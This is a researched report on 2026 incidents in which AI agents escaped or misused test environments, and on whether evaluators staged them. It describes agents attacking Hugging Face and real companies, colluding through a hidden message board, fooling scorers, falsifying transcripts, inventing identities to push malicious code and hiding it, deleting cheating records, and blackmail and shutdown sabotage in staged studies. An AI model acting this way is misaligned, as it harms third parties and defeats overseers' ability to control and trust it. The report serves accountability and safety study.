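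One shared fault is roughly what carelessness would produce, since firms reuse environments to save time. But a saboteur could have caused the same fault by changing one shared setting. The fault affected direct competitors alike, which weakens any suspicion that somebody wanted to embarrass a particular developer.

The clients' reactions are slightly more informative. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all faced embarrassing questions, so they would have had good reason to blame sabotage by a contractor. They could examine what their models had done in the tests, and none of them has accused Irregular of acting deliberately. Globes reported that OpenAI and Anthropic said in August they were still working with the firm. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking, which is how a client would respond to a careless supplier.

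But the clients aren't neutral either. A developer that accused its tester of sabotage would have to explain why it had trusted that tester with an unreleased model. Replacing Irregular would also be difficult, because few organisations can run advanced hacking tests. Globes, citing CNBC, names only two others, METR and Apollo Research.

### How much the models contributed

An open connection leads to a break-in only if the model uses it to attack something. Anthropic's July review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, which is consistent with Irregular's figure of fewer than one in 10,000. The comparison is rough because those runs may not all have been Irregular's. Casar complained that Anthropic hadn't fully explained which models, dates and kinds of test its review covered.

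In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as an honest mistake. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. It now thinks the models showed recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

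Anthropic tested this most thoroughly on Mythos 5, the model behind the harmful package. Researchers took the outputs the model had received from other systems during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of it. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. It could apparently tell that the internet was real, but rarely did so while working on the task.

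The researchers also restarted the run from chosen points with altered evidence. When they made the systems look more real, Mythos 5 became more likely to mention that they might be real, but it carried on about as often. It gave up its original plan to publish the package only when they inserted an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of the restarted runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

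Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company with the matching name was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. In restarted runs, it acted against the company's systems about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to about 23%, most of it harmless browsing, and a direct note from the operator stopped it completely. A clear list of permitted targets, which none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents included, might therefore have prevented the largest group of break-ins despite the open connection.

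These results weaken Effort's conclusion that the humans bear all the responsibility. They also make leaving a connection open seem an unreliable way to cause an incident deliberately, since thousands of runs might pass without one. A saboteur could still expect an incident eventually if the firm ran enough simulations.

He could also improve the odds by giving the model a task it couldn't complete. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so in about a third of runs. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

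An accuser could use this against Irregular, because Frenkel reports that the firm sometimes sets models impossible tasks and scores the techniques they try. Combining an impossible task with an open connection and no list of permitted targets is dangerous, and an expert should probably have seen that. But Anthropic built its simulation after the incidents, and it admits that it had never before tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about what was real. If the models' developer hadn't anticipated the problem, Irregular's engineers may well have missed it too.

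### Irregular's post-mortem and its critics

Irregular's conduct after the discovery looks worse than anything published about its conduct before. In its post-mortem, Irregular traced the problem to "a single evaluation scenario" and said the disclosures weren't materially separate incidents. Anthropic had already reported that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and the January incident came from another exercise. Irregular's description fits the break-ins at the company with the matching name but leaves out the harmful package and the model that scanned thousands of targets.

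The post-mortem states that it will mainly discuss one previously disclosed incident. An Irregular spokesperson told The Record that the cases involved "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". That description is defensible if the issue is unintended internet access, but much less so if it leads readers to think that one unlucky name explains all the cases.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, makes the same objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He points out that separate incidents can share a root cause. He also accuses Irregular of contradicting itself, because elsewhere in the post it mentions "many different" incidents at multiple organisations. This second criticism is weaker, because Irregular is discussing internet access across the industry in that passage and may well mean other cases, such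 as AISI's.

Woodward's complaint about the name is more useful. Irregular blames human oversight, says the real domain wasn't widely known, and adds that new domains can appear after a test is written. The first two explanations are compatible, since a hurried engineer is more likely to miss an obscure website, though Woodward argues that only one of the three can be the cause. But he is right that Irregular should have said whether the domain existed when its engineers chose the name. If it did, their check failed, and if somebody registered it later, their only mistake was not checking again.

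Irregular explained that its logs are hard to monitor. Justin Elze, the chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, said that monitoring them was essentially the firm's job, and that it should have solved the problem before selling the service. Like Zack Korman, he accused the firm of bad work, not of a hidden motive.

Woodward's most serious charge is that an outside reader can't check anything in the post. The post gives no dates or total for the incidents and doesn't name anyone responsible for the promised improvements. The Record contrasts this with AISI's report on its own July test, which named the models, counted the incidents and gave times for the detections. Irregular has to protect confidential clients, a problem AISI doesn't quite share, but Irregular could have published a total without naming anyone.

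In one of its criticisms, The Record incorrectly says the post didn't state whether the third parties affected by Irregular's tests had been notified. The published post states twice that they had, and OpenAI had reported the same thing ten days earlier.

The post-mortem is slightly inconsistent about whose disclosures Irregular waited for. The summary says it waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", while the body says only that the timing allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. The Record's article on the post-mortem still listed three affected developers, so Google's disclosure seems to have come later. The summary was misleading if Irregular already knew about Google's case. Otherwise, Irregular's investigation was less complete than the post-mortem's confident tone suggested. A confidentiality agreement might explain why Irregular didn't name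 Google, but it wouldn't explain why the summary says "all".

Irregular's refusal to say whether other clients were affected and the vague count therefore both fit an attempt to limit the damage. There is also some evidence against this. Irregular told OpenAI about its incident without waiting to be asked, two days after hearing from Anthropic and a day before Anthropic went public, though it may have realised that OpenAI would find out anyway.

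Irregular also played down the incident, whereas somebody who had staged a break-in to win support for regulation would want to alarm legislators. It wrote that the attack on the company with the matching name revealed nothing particularly notable about any model's capabilities, because the site was easy to exploit. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Frenkel that he didn't "think that we have to be afraid". Irregular does use the incidents in its post to argue for more rigorous testing, which it sells, but a firm defending its business after a scandal would make that argument even if it had staged nothing.

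### Facts that would fit sabotage

The published record contains no sign that anyone at Irregular opened the connection in order to cause a break-in. It would suggest intent if an engineer had removed a working block on internet access without recording a reason, or switched off an alarm after it detected traffic leaving the environment, or if somebody had altered the logs once Anthropic began asking questions. A message showing that the engineers knew about the real company when they chose its name would be especially damaging, because it would mean that what looks like the most innocent mistake was a deliberate choice of victim.

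Even that message would explain only some of the incidents, because the harmful package, the research model's intrusion and the January case all happened without the matching name. An accuser who thinks the name was deliberate would still need evidence about the connection, which was open in every case.

METR may uncover some of this evidence. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, which can be extended. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview Anthropic's employees, who have permission to share confidential information. This should help establish what Anthropic knew about the internet access and when. In its description of the agreement, Anthropic doesn't mention interviews with Irregular's engineers or access to Irregular's configuration history, where a deliberate change would be most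 likely to show up.

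## Tests where safeguards were openly switched off or the failure was set up

Anthropic has said openly that it supplied its models to Irregular without classifiers, so finding disabled safeguards in Irregular's records would prove very little. To show sabotage, an accuser has to find evidence that the tester hid a change or wanted somebody to come to harm.

### Why testers remove safeguards

Testers lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do without them. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also says it uses the results to design safeguards for the released version. If the classifiers stayed on, they would lower the score OpenAI uses to judge the need for safeguards.

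Refusals are also a crude measure of danger, since a filter can't always identify who is asking or why. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, reports that Hugging Face's staff pasted the attacker's commands into commercial AI models while investigating the attack, and the filters blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an openly available model they could run themselves.

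Removing the safeguards makes the test more dangerous. OpenAI says the guardrails around its commercial products would have detected the attack as unsafe. The need to measure ability can explain disabling classifiers, since a filter that blocks an attack lowers the model's score, and sometimes allowing an internet connection. It doesn't justify leaving a test unwatched, because an alarm that alerts a person doesn't lower the score.

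Disclosing the settings doesn't answer every objection either. The developer knows which filters are off, and the public can often read about the method. Willison quotes the network restrictions for ExploitGym, a hacking test, that academic researchers published in May 2026. OpenAI was running the test two months later when its models broke out. But Hugging Face had never agreed to bear the risk. A tester can also publish every setting without saying why it chose them, so the permissive-design claim could be true even of a test with no hidden settings.

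### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without an outside evaluation firm. On 8 July 2026 it launched tens of thousands of agents, which are models that can run commands and work through many steps on their own, on these tasks. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and others used an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse requests. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a package server called Artifactory, and a flaw in that server let them out of the test environment.

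The fullest outside account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to leave one another messages in Artifactory. These agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

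The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI had mistakenly given many of them impossible tasks. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. To fool the scorer, they needed to know how it worked, and they hoped Hugging Face had records of other ExploitGym runs that would show them. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. The next day it found a way to upload a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's server leak data, and hundreds of other agents stopped their own work to help.

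OpenAI (2026) initially said, in its disclosure of 21 July, that the models broke in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the scorer mattered more, since many agents already had a way to produce the flag and were sure that no legitimate solution existed. Both accounts describe models cheating on a test, and neither describes a person directing them to Hugging Face.

#### What OpenAI's staff knew

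The conduct of OpenAI's staff matters more to the accusation than the agents' reasoning does. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to that conduct, and OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

On 26 May, agents in training got onto the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic made the server unavailable.

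The advice of 27 June is the closest any of these cases comes to a person knowingly letting a dangerous test continue. It is consistent with the permissive-design claim, but equally consistent with a tired engineer believing the activity was contained. OpenAI's next actions are harder to reconcile with a wish for an escape. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, and OpenAI took the server offline. It then made the password the agents had shared unavailable to new runs, blocked the routes it knew to be vulnerable and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The agents got out the following night through a different flaw that OpenAI didn't know about.

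OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the message board. This is the company's account of its own managers, and Wijk and colleagues didn't check it. Their review concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and left out OpenAI's investigation process, so it provides almost no evidence about who at OpenAI knew what. It is good evidence about the models, because the reviewers received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

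Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained parts the agents had falsified by making one command look like another. The falsifications were small, and the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the scorer rather than people. Still, reconstructing such an incident requires records besides the model's transcript.

Willison told people who dismissed the attack as a marketing stunt that they would now have to include Hugging Face in the conspiracy. OpenAI could in theory have staged the attack without Hugging Face's knowledge, but that is very hard to believe. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, published an account on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to the police. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. If OpenAI had staged the attack, it would have been relying on its victim to announce it, and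 would have risked prosecution. It would also have had to accept damage to its own systems, since Axios reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud.

### The UK institute's open connection

AISI deliberately left the internet connection open in its July test, so the agents did not need to break out. It describes the open connection and the disabled filters as common practice in testing advanced models.

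In 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions that AISI hadn't approved. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task. Some of those other agents later found and used the accounts left for them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

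Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, if GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for one of the ten bad runs. Irregular's figure was fewer than one in 10,000, but the two aren't really comparable, because AISI counted minor actions and set a very hard task, while Irregular's count covers a much wider range of simulations. Still, AISI's result suggests that a tester who wanted an incident in the summer of 2026 could probably have got one within days by giving a strong model a hard task and an internet connection that everyone involved knew about. Secret sabotage would have added legal danger for little gain. The same fact makes the permissive-design claim easier to believe, since a tester could get a dramatic result without departing from normal practice.

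AISI attributes its conduct partly to deliberate choice and partly to error. It had judged the risk of an open connection acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear unsolvable within the intended scope. The prompt can't be the whole cause, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including the lack of rules for using the internet.

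A sceptic could point out that AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the tests in which models practise hacking. AISI left the connection open in those tests partly so that agents could download tools, but a short list of permitted sites would have covered most of that need. Realism is a better reason, but it requires someone to watch what the agent does with the open connection, and AISI had no monitoring built for that purpose.

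AISI, which advises ministers, also wrote that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". An accuser could cite that as AISI using an accident to argue for its own existence. But AISI blamed its own design choices in the same document, told GitHub before publishing, and made the incident public on 4 August, a week after detecting it. It also explicitly denied that a model had escaped from its sandbox, though claiming an escape would have caused more alarm.

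### Frontier Security and Kimi K3

Frontier Security, an American firm that sells model evaluations, used the word "escape" less carefully. In early August 2026 it announced that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had escaped a sandbox. Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* reported the claim, along with a warning that hostile users could exploit a model that anyone can download.

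On 8 August Frontier clarified what had happened. Robinson (2026) explains that the sandbox blocked most of the web, but a list of sites permitted for software maintenance included GitHub. Kimi K3 was supposed to solve hacking challenges that AISI had published, but it found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the official copy of the challenges and read the answers. It cheated through a connection the tester had left available and did not attack anyone.

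Frontier and AISI then argued about whose fault the gap was. Frontier had built its environment with Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and described the connection as an unintended leak. Ticong (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that AISI called the claims "inaccurate and irresponsible", saying that users are responsible for configuring the software and that it publishes guidance on how to do so. AISI's argument seems stronger, because a security testing firm should check which sites its own list permits.

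Of all the cases, this one comes closest to an evaluator getting attention from a failure it had overstated. Frontier had a commercial interest in a striking result, and Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* says the story fed directly into the argument over tighter regulation of open models, which anyone can download and run. Yet Frontier corrected the overstatement itself within days. The overstatement concerned what the model had done, and nobody has suggested that Frontier put GitHub on the list to catch Kimi K3 using it.

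Within about a month, a developer, a government institute and a commercial tester thus all had models go where they shouldn't, and Irregular ran none of these tests. Robinson warns against treating the summer's incidents as one failure repeated. He is right that the mechanisms differed, since OpenAI's models broke through a barrier while AISI had left the way open. But in each case a capable model was trying hard to get a result, and its operator had underestimated how it might use the connections it could reach. The same combination would explain Irregular's break-ins. A break-in therefore isn't a sign of some motive peculiar to Irregular, though the comparison doesn't clear the firm either.

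### Scenarios built to make a model misbehave

Some researchers openly set out to produce alarming behaviour. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, paid members of the public for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) write in *Misalignment Bounty* that the AI safety community needed more compelling examples "to raise awareness of AI risks", an aim that accusers usually have to infer. The first of their eight criteria was "viral potential".

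The other criteria were more sober, requiring that an example fit what current or imminent AI could do and that the misbehaviour arise without contrived prompts. Entrants submitted a prompt and a sealed computing environment. Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in each environment, used a language model to search the logs for misbehaviour, and then had people examine the examples. It received 295 submissions in five weeks and awarded nine of them prizes totalling $3,750.

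The winning entry asked the agent to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, by working out every move itself without a program. With eight disks, this takes 255 moves. The agent wrote a short program to generate them all. The game detected the cheating and recorded it in a file, which the agent tried to delete. This is a good example of a model breaking a clear rule, although little was at stake in a children's puzzle.

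Another winner shows how much the setup can contribute to an agent's behavior. The agent had to audit a list of transactions with a script that contained a bug, and according to the prompt, the quarter couldn't be closed without a successful validation. When the validation failed because the audit had found too few anomalies, the agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious transaction from 10,000 to 1,000 and typed the required total into the report by hand. It later fixed the bug but kept the lower threshold. When asked how it had done the work, it replied that it couldn't share that. Turtayev and colleagues treat the refusal as part of a cover-up. They may be right, but models also refuse harmless questions because of their training, and a single transcript isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

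Palisade disclosed nearly everything a sceptic would want to know. It put the submissions online and marked suggestive phrases in the winning prompts in red. Turtayev and colleagues say that an entrant scripted the part of a rogue AI in one scenario. They also concede that entrants could refine a submission until it met the criteria, which is different from finding misbehaviour in ordinary use, and that they hadn't tested variations of the prompts. Nine winners chosen this way show that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

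#### The blackmail study

The best-known staged scenario comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, in which Anthropic researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 79% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

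These numbers reflect the scenario as much as the models. The researchers had deliberately closed off gentler options, so that the model had to choose between failing and doing harm. They acknowledged this, and added that putting the crucial facts so close together might have made blackmail an unusually obvious move. No real executive was threatened, and the researchers said they had seen no such behaviour in real use. They also released their code. A newspaper reader who saw only the 96% figure could still be badly misinformed, but that would be the fault of whoever left out the setup.

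The strongest criticism of this kind of research came from within the field. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at AISI, compared studies of AI "scheming" with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. The ape researchers read human meaning into their animals' signs and relied heavily on striking anecdotes, without a clear theory of what would count as language. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same habits in work on scheming, where a model's output can look like a plan to anyone already expecting one. Such criticism among evaluators is some evidence against a united campaign to frighten the public.

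Anthropic's study gave partial evidence against the worry that models were only role-playing. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If it had only been acting out a story it recognised, it would be expected to blackmail more often when it wrote that it was being tested. But this argument assumes that the model's written statements reflected what it believed, and Anthropic retreated from that assumption in September 2026, after its review of the Irregular incidents.

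Researchers who build such scenarios also argue that models now need less prompting to misbehave. Turtayev and colleagues say earlier tests required strong nudges, and cite an experiment in which o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. This rate is more useful than a prize-winning transcript because other researchers can change the wording of the prompt and see whether the rate changes.

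The incidents of July 2026 partly support this reply. Nobody scripted the behavior of the agents that invented identities on GitHub or attacked Hugging Face, so the charge of contrivance is weaker against the general claim that a capable model under pressure will break rules to reach its goal. The incidents give much less support to the blackmail study's picture of a model protecting itself. Wijk and colleagues found agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help other agents cheat.

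### What each kind of tester discloses

A staged study differs from a staged accident mainly in what the audience knows. Palisade and Anthropic published their setups along with the results, and the potential victims were fictional. Someone who staged an accident would need the public to believe it was unplanned.

Disclosure is less useful for telling carelessness from sabotage, because neither a tester who is unaware of a fault nor one who caused it deliberately will disclose it at the time of the test. The difference can appear only afterwards, in how the tester explains the fault and whether the tester's records support the explanation.

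| | What the tester discloses | To whom and when | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared weakening | Which safeguards are off, what network access the model has, and the reasons | The developer knows beforehand; the public may learn the details only after an incident | OpenAI's ExploitGym runs; AISI's July test |
| Declared staging | That the scenario is artificial, usually with prompts or code | Readers, together with the results | Palisade's bounty; Anthropic's blackmail study |
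| Careless exposure | Nothing at first, then the fault and its effects | Clients, affected parties and the public, after someone discovers it | Irregular's open connection; Frontier's list of permitted sites |
| Sabotage | Perhaps the ordinary settings, but not the harmful change or its purpose | Nobody, unless an insider or investigator exposes it | No established case involving an AI evaluator |

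## Who gains and who loses when a test causes an incident

Critics who suspect an evaluator of wanting a break-in usually think its motive was to win paid work or slow the AI race. A law requiring outside testing would create the work, and a strict enough law might slow the race. Comparing what a firm stands to gain and lose is a rough check on both motives. The comparison can't show that anyone acted on them, but the accusation is harder to believe if a firm would expect to lose by staging an incident.

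### What an evaluator could gain

Evaluation firms would gain most from a law requiring developers to hire outside testers. The FRONTIER Act, one of the two House bills introduced just after the Hugging Face breach, would impose that duty. It would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The government would license competing organisations to do the checking, according to a press release from Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this model. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive has endorsed the plan.

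Some state measures would benefit evaluators more than others. Illinois's SB 315 provides for mandatory audits. Two California bills from early 2025 offered evaluators less. As introduced, SB 813 would have let developers seek voluntary certification from private bodies, and AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 includes an external auditor, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary.

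This income would matter only to evaluators that charge for their work. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, and AISI is publicly funded. The commercial motive therefore fits Irregular and Gray Swan much better than the nonprofits, which have closer ties to effective altruism.

An incident can also raise an evaluator's standing. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, calling the Hugging Face breach a "wake-up call to take loss of control seriously". The breach gave people who had dismissed such warnings as science fiction a reason to listen to him.

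Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo went further in Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*. He said the industry had been "fortunate that a series of events occurred", because they exposed an unsolved problem without causing severe damage. He wanted the industry to settle both the science and "the regulatory framework" before models did real harm. These remarks are very useful to an accuser. They are evidence that Nevo saw a benefit in the incidents, but very weak evidence that he had wanted one beforehand. He was speaking after the events, and his examples included the Hugging Face attack and AISI's July test, which Irregular didn't run. Being glad of a warning that does little damage is also a common reaction to a near miss.

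People who think advanced AI could kill everyone would value a slower race regardless of how it affected their income, so their motive is separate from the commercial one.

### What it could lose

Irregular depends on the companies it would harm by staging an incident. In Calcalist's 2025 article *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*, Irregular's founders said they had revenue from "the largest labs in the world like OpenAI and Anthropic". A developer that distrusts its tester can stop sending it models. Anthropic halted all its hacking evaluations when it found the break-ins.

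Legal trouble could do more damage. The owners of the affected systems might sue even over an honest mistake, and an employee who deliberately caused a break-in could face prison. Official scrutiny of the developers also puts their contractor at risk, since investigators may ask for its messages and configuration records. Representative Casar has already asked Anthropic what Irregular's staff had noticed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

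A firm could also lose most of its market value. The $450 million valuation usually given for Irregular comes from one unnamed person, described in *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025) as "a source close to the deal". Later reports that repeat the number shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Irregular's revenue was only in the millions at the time, so a valuation of that size must have rested mostly on expected growth, which would disappear if developers stopped trusting the firm.

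That loss hasn't happened. On 23 September 2026, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reported that the firm was negotiating an investment at more than three times its earlier valuation. The round wasn't final and Irregular didn't comment on it. Nevo told the paper that the bad publicity had done no damage, and in the longer interview he claimed that the firm's client relations, visibility and supply of job applicants had all improved.

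Nevo had good reason to sound confident while his company was raising money. He also listed OpenAI as a recent client, although Irregular had named OpenAI as a partner a year earlier. Still, if investors do pay the reported price, an accuser can fairly say that a public failure did Irregular little harm and may even have helped it, without any new law.

We can't tell from Irregular's valuation how much the incident helped the company. Irregular grew from 25 employees to 50 in the year between the two valuations, so investors would probably have paid more for it anyway. They were also paying more for other security companies. Srivastava reports in *Cybersecurity startup Island valued at $6.4 billion amid AI agent security risks* that investors were "pouring money into" the sector, partly because of rogue agents. The valuation of Island, which had nothing to do with the tests, had risen by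 more than 30% since 2025.

Later gains are a poor guide to intent. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, agreed to a sale to Nvidia for about $13 billion within two months, and nobody infers that it arranged its own break-in. Irregular's founders couldn't have known in the spring that their clients would stay. The investors who valued the firm in September believed it had been careless. They would presumably have offered much less if they had believed it had committed a crime.

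### What governments did, and when

An incident can only have caused a policy that came after it. The relevant dates are 21 July 2026, when OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, and 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed the first incidents in Irregular's tests.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Trump signs an order inviting developers to submit models for government testing; officials briefly restrict two Anthropic models | Before both disclosures |
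| 4 June | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan release the draft Great American AI Act | Before both |
| 23 July | Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act | Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a week before Anthropic's |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the voluntary accord | After both |
| 30 September | An official confirms the FTC inquiry | After both, though the inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI's disclosure |

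The FRONTIER Act, the bill that would pay evaluators, has the weaker connection to the incidents. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it came out of the 269-page draft of 4 June. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, also describes it as drawn from that earlier, broader proposal. The breach may have sped it up or won it votes, but its sponsors had already been working on the subject for some time.

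The AI Kill Switch Act was a much more direct response to the Hugging Face breach, which its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited when they introduced it. But the bill would do little to raise an evaluator's income, because federal officials would verify compliance through their own audits and inspections. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers for a government order, such as a system that sabotages a shutdown command or unintended behaviour that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

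The bill wouldn't cover the kind of incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill applies only to systems offered to customers. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Irregular's break-ins also began in tests. This bill would not have helped an evaluator that hoped to win business from such an accident.

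Neither bill had become law by 26 November, when Broadband Breakfast described their progress. Lieu wanted a vote on his before the end of the year and was also drafting another on testing, auditing and disclosure. If that one passes, it would be better evidence that the summer's incidents produced work for evaluators, although Lieu was proposing AI legislation well before they happened.

The White House was another obstacle. Kahn and Forlini report that Trump's June order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or government clearance of models. Officials still became more forceful in practice, mainly because they feared what hackers could do with Anthropic's Mythos model. They restricted exports of two Anthropic models for about two weeks and asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6 Sol. All this happened before the Hugging Face breach. The September accord came after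 it and was still voluntary.

The FTC inquiry is also poor evidence that an incident changed policy. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, although an official didn't confirm the inquiry until the end of September.

Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, describes Washington as "already primed for intervention" by July and treats regulation as a matter of time. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor quoted by Kahn and Forlini, thought the breach alone might not prompt regulation but would add to the alarm over Mythos. Opponents of the Kill Switch Act attribute more influence to the breach. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. Both views can be right, since an incident may determine when a bill appears without making it much more likely that some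 law eventually passes.

The Stanford Review adds that Lieu and Obernolte have both accepted donations from Anthropic, which it ranks second among Lieu's campaign contributors and first among Obernolte's. American law bars companies from giving directly to federal candidates, so such rankings normally count donations from employees and company-linked political committees. If the rankings are right, they are some evidence that a developer has influence in Congress, but not that any evaluator does. Obernolte had also published his draft before the breach.

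Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* names only advocacy groups, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, as backers of the Kill Switch Act. None of them runs the tests that went wrong. The claim that these groups exploited the incident could be true even if no evaluator gained anything.

### When staging would pay

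The gains and losses can go into one simple condition. A firm that cares only about money, and is indifferent to risk, would profit from staging an incident if

s × d × V > q × L

V is the profit a new law would bring to all evaluators together, and s is the firm's share of it. The incident makes the law d percentage points more likely. The chance that somebody exposes the staging is q, and L is what the firm would then lose.

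The following numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a law would be worth $1 billion to evaluators, one firm could expect 10% of that, and the incident made the law 5 percentage points more likely. The firm's expected gain is 0.10 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $5 million. If the chance of exposure is also 5% and the firm would lose its whole reported value of $450 million, the expected loss is $22.5 million, four and a half times the expected gain.

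The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The table gives the value of each input at which the firm would break even if the others stayed the same.

| Quantity | Illustrative value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's share of the gain (s) | 10% | 45% |
| Added chance of a law (d) | 5 points | 22.5 points |
| Industry's gain (V) | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Chance of exposure (q) | 5% | About 1.1% |
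| Firm's loss if exposed (L) | $450 million | $100 million |

Smaller changes to two inputs at once can also reverse the result. With a $3 billion industry gain and a 3% chance of exposure, the firm would expect to gain $15 million and lose $13.5 million. In the original example, using the reported $1.5 billion valuation would raise the expected loss to $75 million, though a firm that expected its value to triple would presumably also have had more to gain. The condition shows what an accuser has to assume, but it can't prove that staging is never profitable.

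#### How realistic the inputs are

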